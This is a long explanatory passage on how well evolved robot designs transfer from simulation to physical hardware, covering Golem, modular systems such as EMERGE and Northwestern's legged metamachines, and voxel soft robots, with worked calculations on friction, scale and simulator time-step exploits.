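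The gap $g$, defined in the previous section, was 0.1 cm for the tetrahedron, 37.1 cm for the arrow and 61.7 cm for the pusher. It rose with the simulated score, as expected if selection favours designs that benefit from simulator errors. Three robots are too few to establish that pattern, but the pusher is at least a partial simulator exploit. Its gait worked, unlike the twitching of Sims's swimmers, but the physical robot scored nearly three-quarters less than the simulated one.

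### Slipping limbs

Lipson and Pollack attribute the shortfall mainly to limbs that slipped on the surface, and conclude that the simulated friction was unrealistic. This fits the way the robots move, because a crawler advances when its pushing limb grips the floor and the rest of its body slides. If that limb slips, part of the stroke moves the limb backwards instead of moving the body forwards. The pusher robot moved about 7 cm per cycle in simulation, but only about 2 cm in reality, after correction for scale. It had no sensors, so it could not detect the slip and adjust its stroke.

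The experiment does not show how much of the loss came from friction alone. Lipson and Pollack could have tested this directly by measuring the grip of the printed plastic on the test surface, putting that value into the simulator, and seeing whether the predicted distances fell to about 22 and 23 cm while the tetrahedron's stayed at 38 cm. They report no such test and do not explain why the tetrahedron did not have the same problem.

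Scale may have affected transfer. The robot printed closest to its simulated size transferred best, and the one that shrank most transferred worst. Multiplying the distance by a scale factor fully corrects for size only if everything else about the robot shrinks in proportion. The standard motors presumably did not, so they would have made up more of a smaller robot's weight and changed how hard each limb pressed on the floor. With only three robots, all of different shapes, nobody can separate the effect of scale from the effect of gait.

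### Why the result is hard to credit to the body rule

Golem restricted evolution in several ways. The bodies contained only printable parts, the simulator allowed only balanced motion, and noise penalised designs that needed exact conditions. The controllers also had no sensors whose readings could differ between simulation and reality. Lipson and Pollack always applied these restrictions together, so the results from the three robots don't show how much each restriction contributed to the transfer.

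The choice of parts explains why the printer could make the bodies, but the absence of momentum exploits must have come from the simulator, which excluded them for any body. Neither the parts nor the noise prevented the friction error, so two of the three robots covered less than half the distance they had covered in simulation.

In 2006, Lipson and colleagues attributed the successful transfer to the way the robots moved. They wrote that a simulator can be accurate enough for direct transfer only for some types of locomotion, such as quasi-static motion. They doubted that anyone could make an equally predictive simulator for fast, dynamic motion, in which small differences at the start can grow into large ones. Their explanation is plausible for the mechanisms, which did transfer, but it overstates the simulator's accuracy on distance. The quasi-static simulator overestimated the distance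 traveled by a factor of 2.6 for the arrow and 3.6 for the pusher.

A follow-up could have separated the effects of noise and balanced motion by evolving robots from the same bars with and without each. Printing three robots for each of the four combinations would have taken about 208 hours at Golem's average print time. The effect of the body rule is harder to isolate this way because the printer cannot make the bodies the rule excludes.

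In Robohub's *Robot bodies and how to evolve them* (2015), the roboticist Alan Winfield called Golem a landmark but wrote that only a handful of robots with evolved bodies had been physically built. As far as he knew, every such project had done all its testing in simulation and built only the final, fittest robot. This leaves the physical performance of the runners-up unmeasured, and of Golem's three robots, the one with the lowest simulated score performed best once built.

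## What happens when evolution must use standard modules?

The printer made new bars and joints for every Golem robot, and nobody had tested those parts before the finished robot crawled. A standard module removes some of that uncertainty. It is a ready-made robot unit, usually with its own motor, that engineers can join to copies of itself. They can weigh one module, measure how much torque its motor produces at each speed, and use the results to simulate every body made of those modules. After a test, they can take the robot apart and reuse the modules.

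Reuse also repeats any error in the simulated module. If the simulated motor is 10% too strong, it is too strong in every joint of every body, and evolution can select a robot that benefits from the error in several joints at once.

Other quantities depend on more than the module. Grip depends on the floor and on how hard the rest of the body presses the foot down. Joints have play, a slight looseness that lets a part move without its motor. One degree of play moves the end of a 25 cm limb by about 4 mm, and the play in several joints can add up along a chain. Commands reach the motors late, and no two copies of a module are exactly alike.

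### Programs that assemble robots

The Brandeis group turned to modules after Golem. In *Evolution of Generative Design Systems for Modular Physical Robots*, Hornby, Lipson and Pollack (2001) responded to the criticism that evolved robots might never become complex enough for practical engineering. They argued that complex designs have to reuse parts, and that reuse also makes robots more efficient to test and build.

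Golem's encoding listed every bar separately, so a robot with three identical legs had to evolve the same leg three times. Hornby and colleagues instead evolved a small program based on a Lindenmayer system, which is a set of rules that repeatedly replace symbols with longer strings of symbols. For example, one rule might replace "body" with "leg, turn, leg, turn, leg", and another might replace "leg" with "joint, bar, joint, bar". A single mutation to the second rule would then change all three legs. Their "modules" can therefore be groups of parts as well as single units, and complex modules can be made from simpler ones.

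According to *Generative Representations for Automated Design of Robots*, a NASA summary of the method, the program compiles into an assembly procedure, a simulated constructor follows the procedure, and a physics simulator tests the resulting robot. As with Brodbeck's glued cubes, the genome describes how to put the robot together. The summary adds that compact programs matter because search time grows roughly exponentially with the number of elements when an encoding uses each element only once.

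The 2001 system produced robots that moved in two dimensions. Hornby, Lipson and Pollack (2003), in *Generative Representations for the Automated Design of Modular Physical Robots*, extended this to three dimensions and reported the first such modular robots to be both evolved and built, with many more components than earlier work that evolved body and controller together. The designs walked, rolled or slid, and the team built some of them. According to the NASA summary, they were more regular and complex than designs evolved without reuse, though still very simple compared with human-designed robots. This comparison doesn't show whether modules narrow the reality gap. Testing that would require distances travelled by both the simulated and the physical robots.

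### Thirty EMERGE robots

*EMERGE Modular Robot* (Moreno and Faiña, 2021) measured those distances for 30 evolved robots. An EMERGE module is a 196-gram block about 8 cm long, built around one off-the-shelf servomotor that turns up to 100 degrees either way. Its four connection faces each have four magnets and also pass power and commands to the next module. Every robot starts from a larger base module, which has eight connection faces and no motor.

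The magnetic connectors are a safety feature. Each can withstand about 1.2 newton-metres of torque, while the motor can produce 1.8, so a robot that strains too hard separates at its connectors before it breaks. Moreno and Faiña included this limit in the simulator, but set it to 1 newton-metre because vibration weakens the real connectors. Each failure multiplied a robot's score by 0.8, so a design that lost one connection had to travel 25% farther to make up for it.

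The evolutionary program repeatedly added modules to its robots, gave the bodies and then the controllers time to adapt, and pruned modules that did not help. Each controller used one sine wave per motor. Evolution could change only the timing of each wave, and the controllers used no sensor readings of the robot's surroundings or posture. Fitness was the distance travelled between the 6th and 38th seconds of a trial. Excluding the first six seconds kept a robot's initial lurch from counting, much as Sims had let his creatures collapse before scoring them.

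Moreno and Faiña ran evolution 30 times, testing 25,000 designs in each run, and built the winner of every run. The winners had a median of nine modules and a median simulated distance of 2.27 metres. A person could assemble any of them in under five minutes (median 191 seconds) with help from a program that used a camera to check each module's position.

Assembly this fast changes which experiments are practical. At 191 seconds each, assembling all 25,000 designs from one run would take about 55 days of continuous work. At Golem's average print time, one printer would need about 49 years. *Reusability vs Morphological Space in Physical Robot Evolution* (2020) also proposes accepting fewer possible bodies in return for a fast, reusable system that can evolve robots in the real world. Moreno and Faiña eventually want a robot arm to assemble, test and dismantle the bodies without human help.

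All 30 robots could be built, but they did not travel as far as predicted. Moreno and Faiña tested each physical robot five times, according to their description of the method (ten in their abstract). They also reran each robot's simulation ten times with slight random noise in the motor commands. On average, the middle half of a robot's noisy simulated runs fell between 1.50 and 1.98 metres, and the middle half of its physical runs between 1.11 and 1.17 metres. The physical robots therefore covered roughly two-thirds of the noisy simulated distance, and about half the distance for which they had been selected.

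The simulated floor and modules did not change between the 2.27-metre result and the shorter distances simulated with noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, which is about half a degree if the unit is radians, as it is for the motor range. The designs had evolved in a simulator that gave each one exactly the same result every time, so some winners probably owed part of their score to precise timing.

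Eleven of the 30 physical robots travelled less than 0.8 metres. Six of them lost a connection, two barely moved because of too little traction, and three went in circles. The physical robots lost more connections than the simulated ones, even though the simulator included a cautious limit on connector load. A limit taken from a single connector is hard to apply to a whole robot, where the load depends on vibration, impacts and the weight of everything farther along the limb.

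Moreno and Faiña attribute the shorter distances to friction between the modules and the ground, the shape of the modules, and small differences in the connectors' magnetic force. Because the computer was also tracking the robots by camera, it could send the motors only 10 commands a second instead of the planned 20. This made the motors vibrate, so the team capped their speed at 25 revolutions per minute to smooth the motion. The cap alone should not have shortened the strokes, because a sine wave with the amplitude and frequency they used never requires more than 15 revolutions per minute, but it could have slowed a motor that had fallen behind under load.

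### One motor and 18 docks

The legged metamachines, developed at Northwestern University, use larger and stronger modules. In *Agile legged locomotion in reconfigurable modular robots*, Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) describe a module with two rigid links that meet at a central sphere. The sphere contains a battery, a circuit board and one motor, which turns one link relative to the other. A module is about half a metre long and can roll, turn and jump by itself. In a larger robot, the same module can be a leg, a spine or a tail. Northwestern University's *These robots are born to run — and never die* (2026) announced the study's publication in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

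Modules bolt together at docks on the sphere and along the links. Each module has 18 docks, and any two docks can meet at three different angles, so two modules can join in $18 \times 18 \times 3 = 972$ ways. In 144 of these the modules get in each other's way, which leaves 828. The modules are identical, so swapping them gives the same body, and most bodies appear in the count twice. The exceptions are 42 bodies in which both modules use the same dock, which appear only once. Adding those 42 again and halving the total gives the number of different two-module bodies:

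$$\frac{828 + 42}{2} = 435.$$

For larger bodies, Yu and colleagues use an estimate. A body of $N$ modules has $16N + 2$ free docks, and a new module can attach to each of them by any of its 18 docks at three angles, or about $864N$ ways in total. After allowing for identical modules, the number of different bodies is about

$$\frac{864^{N-1}}{N},$$

which is roughly $10^{11}$ for five modules. The estimate ignores modules that would collide, so fewer bodies than this can actually be assembled. Standard modules still need a buildability check for this reason, and Yu and colleagues discarded any randomly generated body whose parts overlapped with every joint at zero.

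### Searching with eight numbers

Yu and colleagues first wrote each body as a list of connections. Four integers describe each connection: which existing module the new one joins, which dock it uses on that module, which of its own docks it uses, and at what angle. A five-module body has four connections, so it needs 16 integers. Changing one integer can move a leg to the other end of the robot, which makes these lists awkward to search.

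They therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses a description and the other reconstructs it. After training on 500,000 random bodies, it could represent a body with eight continuously varying numbers. If the second network produced an impossible connection, such as two modules on one dock, the program replaced it with the nearest valid one, a repair rule like the one in the ARE project.

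The search then repeated four steps:

1. Choose eight numbers and turn them into a body.
2. Train a controller for that body in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries out movements and adjusts itself to earn more reward.
3. Score the body by its average reward over the last 10% of training episodes.
4. Use all the scores so far to choose the next eight numbers.

The last step, Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model that predicts the score of every possible design and how uncertain each prediction is. It then picks a design that looks promising or lies in a region the search has not explored. This is not a classical evolutionary algorithm, because it has no population, parents or mutations, although Northwestern University's announcement describes an evolutionary algorithm that "bred" new designs by combining or mutating them. Like an evolutionary algorithm,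 Bayesian optimisation looks for high simulated scores, so it can also favour designs that exploit simulator errors.

Six searches using the compressed eight-number code found significantly better designs, on average, than six using the uncompressed description. All 12 searches found bodies that scored higher in simulation than a four-legged robot the team had designed by hand.

But the encoding also excluded some bodies that people can build. When Yu and colleagues compressed and reconstructed their own quadruped, the result had shifted front legs, a longer spine and only one hind leg. They found no set of eight numbers that produced the original. The set of bodies the search can reach, $X$, therefore left out part of the buildable set $B$. A different encoding might let the search reach those bodies, but a better fabrication process would not, because they can already be built.

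### A score that does not reward the fastest robot

The main part of the walking reward depended on the forward speed $v$, in metres per second:

$$r_{\text{forward}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(0.6 - v)^2}{0.15}\right).$$

The speed term is highest, at 1, when the robot moves at exactly 0.6 metres per second. It falls to 0.09 when the robot stands still or moves at 1.2 metres per second. A creature that shot forward at several metres per second, as Sims's twitching swimmers might have, would earn almost nothing from the term. An exploit could still help a weak body reach 0.6 metres per second, but enlarging the exploit further would bring no benefit.

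The program also penalized rapid joint acceleration, joint speeds above 10 radians per second (about 95 revolutions per minute) and letting the central spheres touch the floor. It smoothed the controller's commands and limited each simulated motor to the torque the real one can produce at the same speed. The standard module was a clear advantage here because a single torque curve covered every joint in every candidate. The module also provided the joint-speed limit that a buildability rule needs to rule out creatures that twitch.

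### Three robots outdoors

Yu and colleagues built three of the automatically designed robots, with three, four and five modules. The controllers, trained entirely in simulation, ran on the physical robots without further training. The robots crossed grass, gravel, sand, mud, tree roots, leaves and uneven bricks. Separate controllers let them turn in the air while jumping and get back on their feet after someone flipped them with a wooden plank. Golem's quasi-static simulator could not have represented these movements. Sam Kriegman, who led the study, called the robots the first to go outdoors after evolving inside a computer.

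On flat ground, the three robots also ranked in speed as the simulation had predicted, unlike Golem's three. This is encouraging, but a random order would match the prediction one time in six, so it is much weaker evidence than the successful transfer of all three gaits.

As with the xenobots, both the simulator's ranking and the designers' preferences influenced which robots were built. The three-module robot was at the 95th percentile, and the team chose it partly because it was easy to assemble, although the announcement describes all three robots as the best designs that evolution found. It also came from searches that favoured tall, symmetrical bodies with paired legs. The searches that produced the four- and five-module robots did not have this guidance.

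The team also used the hand-designed quadruped to test how well modular bodies cope with damage. They trained a separate controller for each of several kinds of limb loss, then trained one larger network on recordings of all these controllers. In simulation, this network usually moved the damaged robot farther than the original walking controller did, including after some combinations of losses it hadn't been trained on. A severed module still has a motor and a battery, so it can roll away by itself. Each module also has enough computing power to control itself, but in these experiments a remote computer ran the controllers and sent commands over WiFi.

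### How much credit the modules deserve

EMERGE and the metamachines both used standard modules with one motor each, yet one set of robots transferred much better than the other. The projects differ in almost everything else:

| | EMERGE | Legged metamachines |
|---|---|---|
| Connection between modules | Magnets | Bolts |
| Controller | Fixed sine waves | Neural network that reads tilt, rotation and joint angles |
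| Random variation while designs competed | None | Moderate changes in mass and friction, among others |
| Score | Distance, reduced for broken connections | Mainly closeness to 0.6 metres per second |
| Automatically designed robots built | 30 | 3 |
| Physical result | About two-thirds of the noisy simulated distance; 11 robots under 0.8 metres | All three walked outdoors and kept their predicted order of speed on flat ground |

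The EMERGE results show that standard modules alone are not enough for reliable transfer. Several of EMERGE's failures correspond to features that the metamachines had and it lacked. EMERGE joined its modules with magnets, which separate under loads that the metamachines' bolts can hold. Its controllers replayed sine waves, so a robot that started to turn would keep going in a circle. The metamachines' controllers sensed the robot's rotation and could correct the turn.

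The metamachine controllers also learned with domain randomisation, which varies properties such as mass and friction during training. While the bodies were competing, friction ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 and mass varied by 10% either way. Once the bodies were chosen, the team trained the controllers further with friction between 0.4 and 0.8 and mass varying by 20%. These later conditions prepared the controllers for the physical robots but did not affect which bodies were selected.

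Training handled delay similarly. The remote computer sent new joint targets 20 times a second, so a command that arrived one step late was 50 milliseconds old. In that time, a joint turning at 10 radians per second moves nearly 29 degrees. During training, the simulated module used either the current command or the previous one, with equal probability, so the controller could not rely on commands taking effect immediately.

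These precautions would also work for a robot with a custom-made body. Yu and colleagues could find out how much the modules contributed by retraining the same three robots without the random variation and measuring how far their real-world speeds fell. The robots already exist, so this would take little more than computing time. They could instead give a custom-printed body the same training, but that would require a new robot and measurements of its parts.

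### Copies that are not identical

A simulator normally gives every module of one type the same length, mass and strength. Real copies differ because printed parts vary, magnets differ slightly in strength, screws loosen and motors wear. Moreno and Faiña name small differences in magnetic force as one cause of EMERGE's shortfall, but they do not separate the effect of these differences from that of friction or module shape.

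Modular robot arms are a useful comparison because they are bolted down, which removes most of the uncertainty about ground contact. Mayer and Althoff (2025), in *Holistic Optimization of Modular Robots*, used a genetic algorithm to choose an arm's modules, base position and movements together. The arm had to move its tip between set points as quickly as possible, as when loading a machine tool. The program first rejected arms that were too short to reach, then counted missing modules and checked for collisions and excessive motor torque. Unlike the ARE test, which gave every unbuildable robot a zero, this method ranks failed designs by how far they get through the checks and how badly they fail, so selection can still favor those closer to working.

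Mayer and Althoff successfully deployed the optimised arm in nine of ten real-world cases, each in less than an hour. Their method almost always achieved the predicted cycle time. This is good evidence that known modules transfer well when the robot does not have to push against the floor. Deployment was not strictly zero-shot, because it included a few minutes of adapting the program in the manufacturer's software.

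Their model treats the arm as perfectly stiff and describes it by the types of module it contains, so two copies of one type are identical. In reality, small errors grow along the arm. Take an invented arm one metre long with six evenly spaced joints, the first at its base, and suppose that each module is misaligned by 0.2 degrees. An error at the base swings the whole arm, while an error at the last joint swings only the final sixth of it. If all six errors point the same way, the tip misses by

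$$0.0035 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{5}{6} + \tfrac{4}{6} + \tfrac{3}{6} + \tfrac{2}{6} + \tfrac{1}{6}\right) \approx 0.012 \text{ metres},$$

where 0.0035 is 0.2 degrees in radians. That is 12 mm, from modules that would each look correct on a workbench. If the errors have random directions, a typical miss is about half as large. Measuring one module and assuming that the rest match it cannot reveal this error, but a technician can measure every copy, or correct the arm's stopping points after assembly.

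In a walking robot, the same misalignment might make one leg land early or turn a straight path into a curve. Repeated runs with the same modules will not reveal it, because the robot will curve the same way each time. The physical EMERGE robots varied less between runs than the noisy simulated ones did, which suggests that much of their shortfall was consistent rather than random. Building one design several times from different copies of the modules would show how much of the shortfall came from the particular modules used, and each EMERGE rebuild would take about three minutes.

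## Do voxel lattices prevent exploits, and do voxel robots work when built?

A voxel, a cube of material that fills one cell of a regular lattice, is an even simpler standard part than a motorised module. Some voxels are passive, while others swell and shrink, moving the robot by pushing against their neighbours and the floor. Restricting evolution to these cubes makes every body easy to describe and, in principle, possible to assemble layer by layer.

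Restricting bodies to voxel lattices has not prevented exploits. In one of the clearest examples, voxel robots evolved to have only a few cubes. Researchers have built few of the voxel robots they designed in simulation. In the broadest comparison of simulated and physical robots, the two best designs crawled in the opposite direction to that predicted.

### A body as a grid of cubes

The simplest encoding is a table with one entry per cell. *Evolution Gym* (2022), by Jagdeep Bhatia and colleagues, introduced a two-dimensional simulator in which each cell is empty, rigid, soft, a muscle that stretches horizontally or a muscle that stretches vertically. A five-by-five grid has $5^{25}$ (about $3 \times 10^{17}$) possible tables, though many describe bodies in separate pieces.

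In *Social Learning Strategies for Evolved Virtual Soft Robots*, de Bruin, Glette and colleagues (2026) mutate a body by changing one to three cells, and undo the mutation if the body is no longer in one piece or has fewer than five voxels. This is a basic buildability check, but it doesn't cover how air or power would reach each muscle.

A table that lists every cell becomes unwieldy in three dimensions. In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) used a grid of 10 by 10 by 10 cells and four materials. Two were muscles that changed volume by 20%, one expanding while the other contracted, and the other two were soft and stiff passive tissue. Listing every cell took 5,000 numbers, so they also tried a compositional pattern-producing network, a small network of mathematical functions. It takes the coordinates of each cell and returns whether the cell is filled and with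 which material. Functions such as sine waves vary smoothly, so neighbouring cells usually get the same material.

Over 35 runs of each encoding, the network produced much faster robots than the list did. The network's bodies had large patches of muscle that expanded together, while the list's bodies were jumbles of cubes that worked against one another. Large patches should also be easier to build, because neighbouring muscle cubes can share an air supply.

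### Cubes as masses and springs

Cheney and colleagues used a simulator by Jonathan Hiller and Hod Lipson. Later work with its physics engine, Voxelyze, includes a simulated four-legged robot by Kriegman, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Automated shapeshifting for function recovery in damaged robots*. The engine puts a single mass at the centre of each cube and joins neighbouring masses with springy beams that resist stretching, bending and twisting. A muscle is a cube whose beams change their resting length. In the four-legged robot, the resting length of cube $i$ at time $t$ was approximately

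$$\ell_i(t) = b_i + A \sin(2\pi f t + \phi_i),$$

where $b_i$ is its normal length of 1 cm, $A$ is about 0.145 cm and $f$ is five cycles per second. At its longest, the cube has swollen to about one and a half times its normal volume. Evolution chose the phase $\phi_i$, which sets when each cube swells relative to the others.

Evolution Gym also uses masses and springs, with crossed springs bracing each square, and pushes overlapping bodies apart with a force. These models take much less computation than simulating a continuous block of rubber, but they still need very short time steps because light masses on stiff springs oscillate quickly. A four-second trial of the four-legged robot needed about 26,500 steps of about 0.15 milliseconds each.

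### Small bodies that vibrated across the ground

Cheney's team used a rule of thumb to lengthen the time step when it seemed safe. Lehman and colleagues describe how evolution exploited it:

1. The simulator judged a body's stability by its number of cells. Bodies with many cells got short time steps, and bodies with few cells got long ones.
2. Over the generations, the bodies shrank to only a few cells, which gave them long time steps.
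3. During one long step, the lowest cells could move from above the ground to below it before the simulator detected a collision.
4. The simulator then applied an upward force to push the buried cells back out.
5. Repeated pushes made the body vibrate and drift swiftly across the ground.

A simple calculation shows why the length of the step matters so much. A cell moving down at speed $v$ can sink a distance $v\,\Delta t$ before the next check. If the correcting force acts like a spring of stiffness $k$, the simulator then treats that spring as already compressed, with a stored energy of up to

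$$\tfrac{1}{2} k (v\,\Delta t)^2.$$

On a real floor, the falling cube would have to slow down to supply this energy. The simulation adds the energy without slowing the cube, and a time step ten times as long can add a hundred times as much.

The lattice did not prevent this exploit. A body of a few cubes is about the easiest voxel robot to build, so a buildability rule would have allowed it. The lattice does exclude some of the bodies of Sims's creatures, such as those with tiny parts that twitch on hinges, but the vibrating robots needed only a floor and a long time step.

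To fix the problem, the team increased the damping where a body touched the ground, raised the minimum body size, and changed the time-step calculation so that cells sank less. The damping and time-step changes corrected the simulator. The size limit excluded small bodies because the simulator handled them badly, even though they may have been buildable. Lehman and colleagues don't report how much each change contributed. Rerunning evolution with all eight combinations of changes would show whether the size limit was still necessary once the simulator had been corrected.

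A minimum size can exclude good robots along with exploits. The two best designs in a later hardware study each had only five cubes.

The scoring could also have made this exploit worse. In some of their 2013 runs, Cheney and colleagues multiplied a robot's distance by the fraction of the grid it left empty. A robot that filled 400 of the 1,000 cells scored 60% of its distance, while one that filled ten would have scored 99%. They meant the penalty to imitate the effort of carrying weight. In a simulator with the time-step fault, it would have added to the advantage small bodies already had.

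The same study describes a common gait called "Jitter", in which a long body bounces its back end up and down to push itself forward. It evolved only in runs with a penalty. Jitter may not be an exploit, since a real rubber block might also bounce forwards. Rerunning the robot with half the time step would be a quick test, because a gait that depends on sinking into the ground should slow down sharply.

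### Limits on actuation frequency

Later voxel studies often limit how fast the muscles can pulse, although they rarely give exploits as the reason. The most direct case is *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* (2024), which uses Evolution Gym. Its controller chooses new muscle lengths only every fifth time step, "to limit high-frequency dynamics that might lead to unstable behavior". A full cycle of expansion and contraction therefore takes at least ten steps instead of two.

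Evolution Gym also delays the muscles' response to each command. Bhatia and colleagues write that this favours longer, smoother motions, which are closer to what a real actuator can do. *A soft robot that adapts to environments through shape change* (2020) includes a limit specific to its robot's mechanism. The simulated robot has inflatable bladders around a pressurised core, and how much a bladder can expand depends on the pressure in the core.

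Many other studies fix the frequency. In *Morphological Cognition* (2025), for example, each muscle follows a set sine wave. A fixed rate isn't always realistic. *Regenerating Soft Robots through Neural Cellular Automata* (2021) tests its two-dimensional robots for ten cycles in a quarter of a second, or 40 cycles per second. The xenobot team, by comparison, settled on two contractions per second.

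A few studies let the search choose the pulse frequency. *Robustness for Free* (2023) used a two-legged robot of five voxels and let the search adjust the frequency and size of the pulses and the timing of the robot's three columns.

A frequency limit addresses exploits like that of Sims's twitching swimmers, but it probably would not have stopped the vibrating voxel robots. The muscles in Cheney and colleagues' 2013 system already pulsed at a set frequency, and the extra energy came from the ground.

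Fixing the frequency can even make a design more fragile. Hiller and Lipson's paper on their simulator, *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects* (2012), includes a four-legged robot that walks partly by swinging its head from side to side at resonance. Resonance is real physics, but it requires the pulse rate to closely match the body's natural frequency. If the real material is a little softer than the simulated one, the head may swing much less.

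### A foam robot in a pressure chamber

In *Automatic Design and Manufacture of Soft Robots*, Hiller and Lipson (2012) also built designs they had evolved. They started with beams of hard and soft material, evolved to bend into chosen shapes when fixed at one end. They report that the physical beams matched the predictions to within 0.5 to 7.6%. They then evolved voxel robots that moved forward and built one, whose performance matched the simulation with an error of 15%.

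The robot was made of layers of silicone foam glued together, with no motors, wires or tubes. It worked inside a chamber where the air pressure rose and fell. Foam with sealed bubbles shrinks as the surrounding pressure rises and swells as the pressure falls. Air passes freely through foam with open pores. The sealed foam acted as the muscle, and its volume changed by about 20% in each pressure cycle.

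An error of 15% is small compared with those in Golem, whose arrow and pusher fell 62% and 73% short of their predicted distances after correction for scale. The chamber probably helped, because it applied the same pressure to all the muscle at once, much as a simulator applies one sine wave to all its muscle voxels, and the robot carried no equipment missing from the simulation.

The drawback was that the robot could move only inside the chamber. Lipson, in *Challenges and Opportunities in Soft Robotics*, calls it untethered and says its motion closely matched the simulation. Both descriptions are fair, but the chamber was effectively part of the robot, and a robot crossing a field can't take a chamber with it. A single robot also can't show whether other designs would have transferred as well.

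### The silicone robot that could not walk

Kriegman, Walker and colleagues instead put the air inside the body, in the robot of 140 silicone cubes mentioned earlier, which had 108 cubes in the torso and eight in each of four legs. They were studying recovery from damage. In simulation, the intact robot travelled 37 to 46 cm, or six to eight body lengths, in four seconds. The team then removed parts of it in nine ways, from half a leg to three-quarters of the body.

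Evolution could either retune the timing of the remaining muscles or keep the old timing and change the resting size of each remaining cube. Across 20 controllers for each type of damage, reshaping the body restored at least as much movement as retuning did, and often more. Some robots that had lost all four legs grew bulges that worked as legs, and ended up faster than before.

The team reproduced shape changes in silicone by inflating the chosen cubes by hand, but it did not reproduce walking. The physical robot rested on a glass dish that held its legs off the table.

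Later the same year, Kriegman, Mohammadi Nasab and colleagues explained the failure in *Scalable sim-to-real transfer of soft robot designs* (2019). The thin-walled robot could not fully support its own weight, and its feet had too much friction. In simulation, each of the 140 cubes had its own timing, but the physical robot's active cubes were all connected to a single air inlet, so they swelled together and the symmetrical robot only pulsed in place.

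The body was therefore buildable, but the hardware did not include the air supply its controller needed. A rule that covers only cube positions does not account for the air supply. The ARE project's limit on motor current showed the same problem with electrical power, and in both cases the connections between parts restrict the robot as much as the parts do.

The weight problem comes from the geometry of hollow cubes. Kriegman and colleagues estimate the pressure inside an inflated voxel by treating it as a sphere:

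$$p = \frac{2E\epsilon t}{r}.$$

Here $E$ is the stiffness of the silicone, $\epsilon$ the amount it stretches, $t$ the wall thickness and $r$ the radius. A higher pressure lets the voxel push harder. Thicker walls raise the pressure but add weight in the same proportion. Making the voxel smaller works better, because halving its size with the same wall thickness doubles the pressure at a given stretch and cuts the wall area, and so the weight, to roughly a quarter.

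The second 2019 team shrank its cubes from 3 cm to 1.5 cm and kept the walls at 1 mm, which reduced the mass of each cube from 4.3 grams to 1.2 grams.

### A complete search of 6,561 designs

With these smaller cubes, the team developed a construction kit for robots that fit in a grid of 2 by 2 by 2 cells. Each cell can be empty, passive or active, so there are

$$3^8 = 6{,}561$$

possible arrangements. The number of distinct robots is smaller, because the count includes the same body facing in different directions. The team simulated all 6,561 in under two hours on one 16-core processor, so it did not need evolution to search for the best. Choosing the highest scores from a complete list still favours simulator errors, just as evolution does.

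The simulated muscles could expand but not contract below their resting size, because when the team sucked air out of a real silicone cube, its walls buckled in ways that are hard to simulate. This restriction reduced the range of possible gaits. All the active cubes swelled by 90% at the same time, four times a second. The score was the straight-line distance the body moved in any direction over 15 cycles, after a quarter of a second to settle.

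When all the muscles pulse together, nothing makes a symmetrical robot move one way rather than another. A solid cube of eight active voxels, for example, scored zero. The useful designs had more weight or more muscle on one side.

The team built 108 designs, including the 100 with the highest scores. To make the cubes, they poured silicone into a mould that turned slowly as the coating set. They punched holes between neighbouring active cubes to let air pass, inflated the cubes under water to find leaks, sealed the leaks, and then glued the layers together. The materials and equipment for fifty robots cost $622, or about $12 each.

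Only nine of the 108 robots were connected to an air supply and tested. The other 99 show that the kit can produce many shapes, but they provide no evidence about movement. Kriegman and colleagues call them sketches, and argue that robot designers should make many rough physical versions before committing to a detailed one. They count all 108 when they claim to have transferred an order of magnitude more designs than any other method. The largest number of bodies in their table of earlier work is 16.

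### The right ranking and the wrong direction

Each of the nine robots made three runs of 90 pulses on a surface dusted with cornstarch to reduce friction. Seven filled the whole cube with active and passive voxels. The other two had a flat square of four voxels with a fifth attached to its face as a limb. Only the limb was active in one of these, and only the square in the other.

These two limbed robots travelled farthest both in simulation and in reality. If the real order had been random, the same pair would have come out on top only once in 36 times. The simulation therefore reflected something real about which bodies move well, though it may have been as basic as limbed bodies moving better than solid blocks.

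Both real robots moved backwards. The first pushed itself along with its active limb in simulation, but the real one used the limb to pull itself. The second was meant to push off with its active square, but the real square pulled.

The score hid the error because it counted distance in any direction. Suppose a robot moves 10 cm forwards in simulation and 10 cm backwards in reality. Under this score, the gap $g$ is zero. If the score counted only forward movement, the gap would be 20 cm, and a robot that had to deliver something would fail completely. The xenobots did better on direction, with five of six organisms moving the predicted way, but all six had the same design.

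Kriegman and colleagues compared the distance real robots moved in 90 pulses with the distance simulated robots moved in 23, so a real robot that covered the same distance would have moved only about a quarter as far per pulse. The test therefore supports the simulator's ranking of the best two designs much better than its predictions of speed.

### Why no friction setting worked

Friction seemed the likely cause of the errors in heading, so the team repeated the simulations with many combinations of static friction and kinetic friction, which slows a foot that is already sliding. No combination gave the correct heading for all nine robots.

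The cubes might have been too coarse to represent how silicone touches the floor, so Kriegman and colleagues replaced each one with 27 smaller cubes and repeated the search. Again, no setting matched all nine headings. They concluded that Coulomb's law of friction may be too simple for this kind of movement.

A crawler with two feet shows why changing the friction coefficient may not help. As its body lengthens, the foot with the stronger grip acts as an anchor and the other slides, so the body moves away from the anchor. Under Coulomb's law with a single coefficient $\mu$, the grip of each foot is $\mu N$, where $N$ is the load on it. Doubling $\mu$ doubles both grips, so the foot with the larger load remains the anchor. Separate coefficients for resting and sliding feet allow more variation, but neither depends on the contact area.

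Soft silicone can also stick to a surface, and this part of the grip grows with the area. A simple model adds the two:

$$F = \mu N + \tau A,$$

where $A$ is the contact area and $\tau$ is the resistance to sliding per unit of area. In an invented example, one foot is narrow but carries most of the weight, and the other is wide but lightly loaded:

| Foot | Load (N) | Area (cm²) | Grip from load, with $\mu = 0.5$ (N) | Added grip from area, with $\tau = 100$ Pa (N) | Total (N) |
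|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| Wide | 0.02 | 2.0 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.030 |

Under Coulomb's law, the narrow foot has twice the grip of the wide one, so it acts as the anchor. When friction also depends on contact area, the wide foot becomes the anchor and the crawler can reverse direction.

Kriegman and colleagues suggest this explanation for their own robots, citing earlier experiments by Carmel Majidi and colleagues in which a soft robot anchored itself at its narrow contact on slippery surfaces and at its wide contact on sticky ones. The explanation fits the reversal well, but Kriegman and colleagues did not add an area term to the simulator in their 2019 study and check whether it then predicted all nine headings correctly. The test would have been informative and taken little work, since the data already existed.

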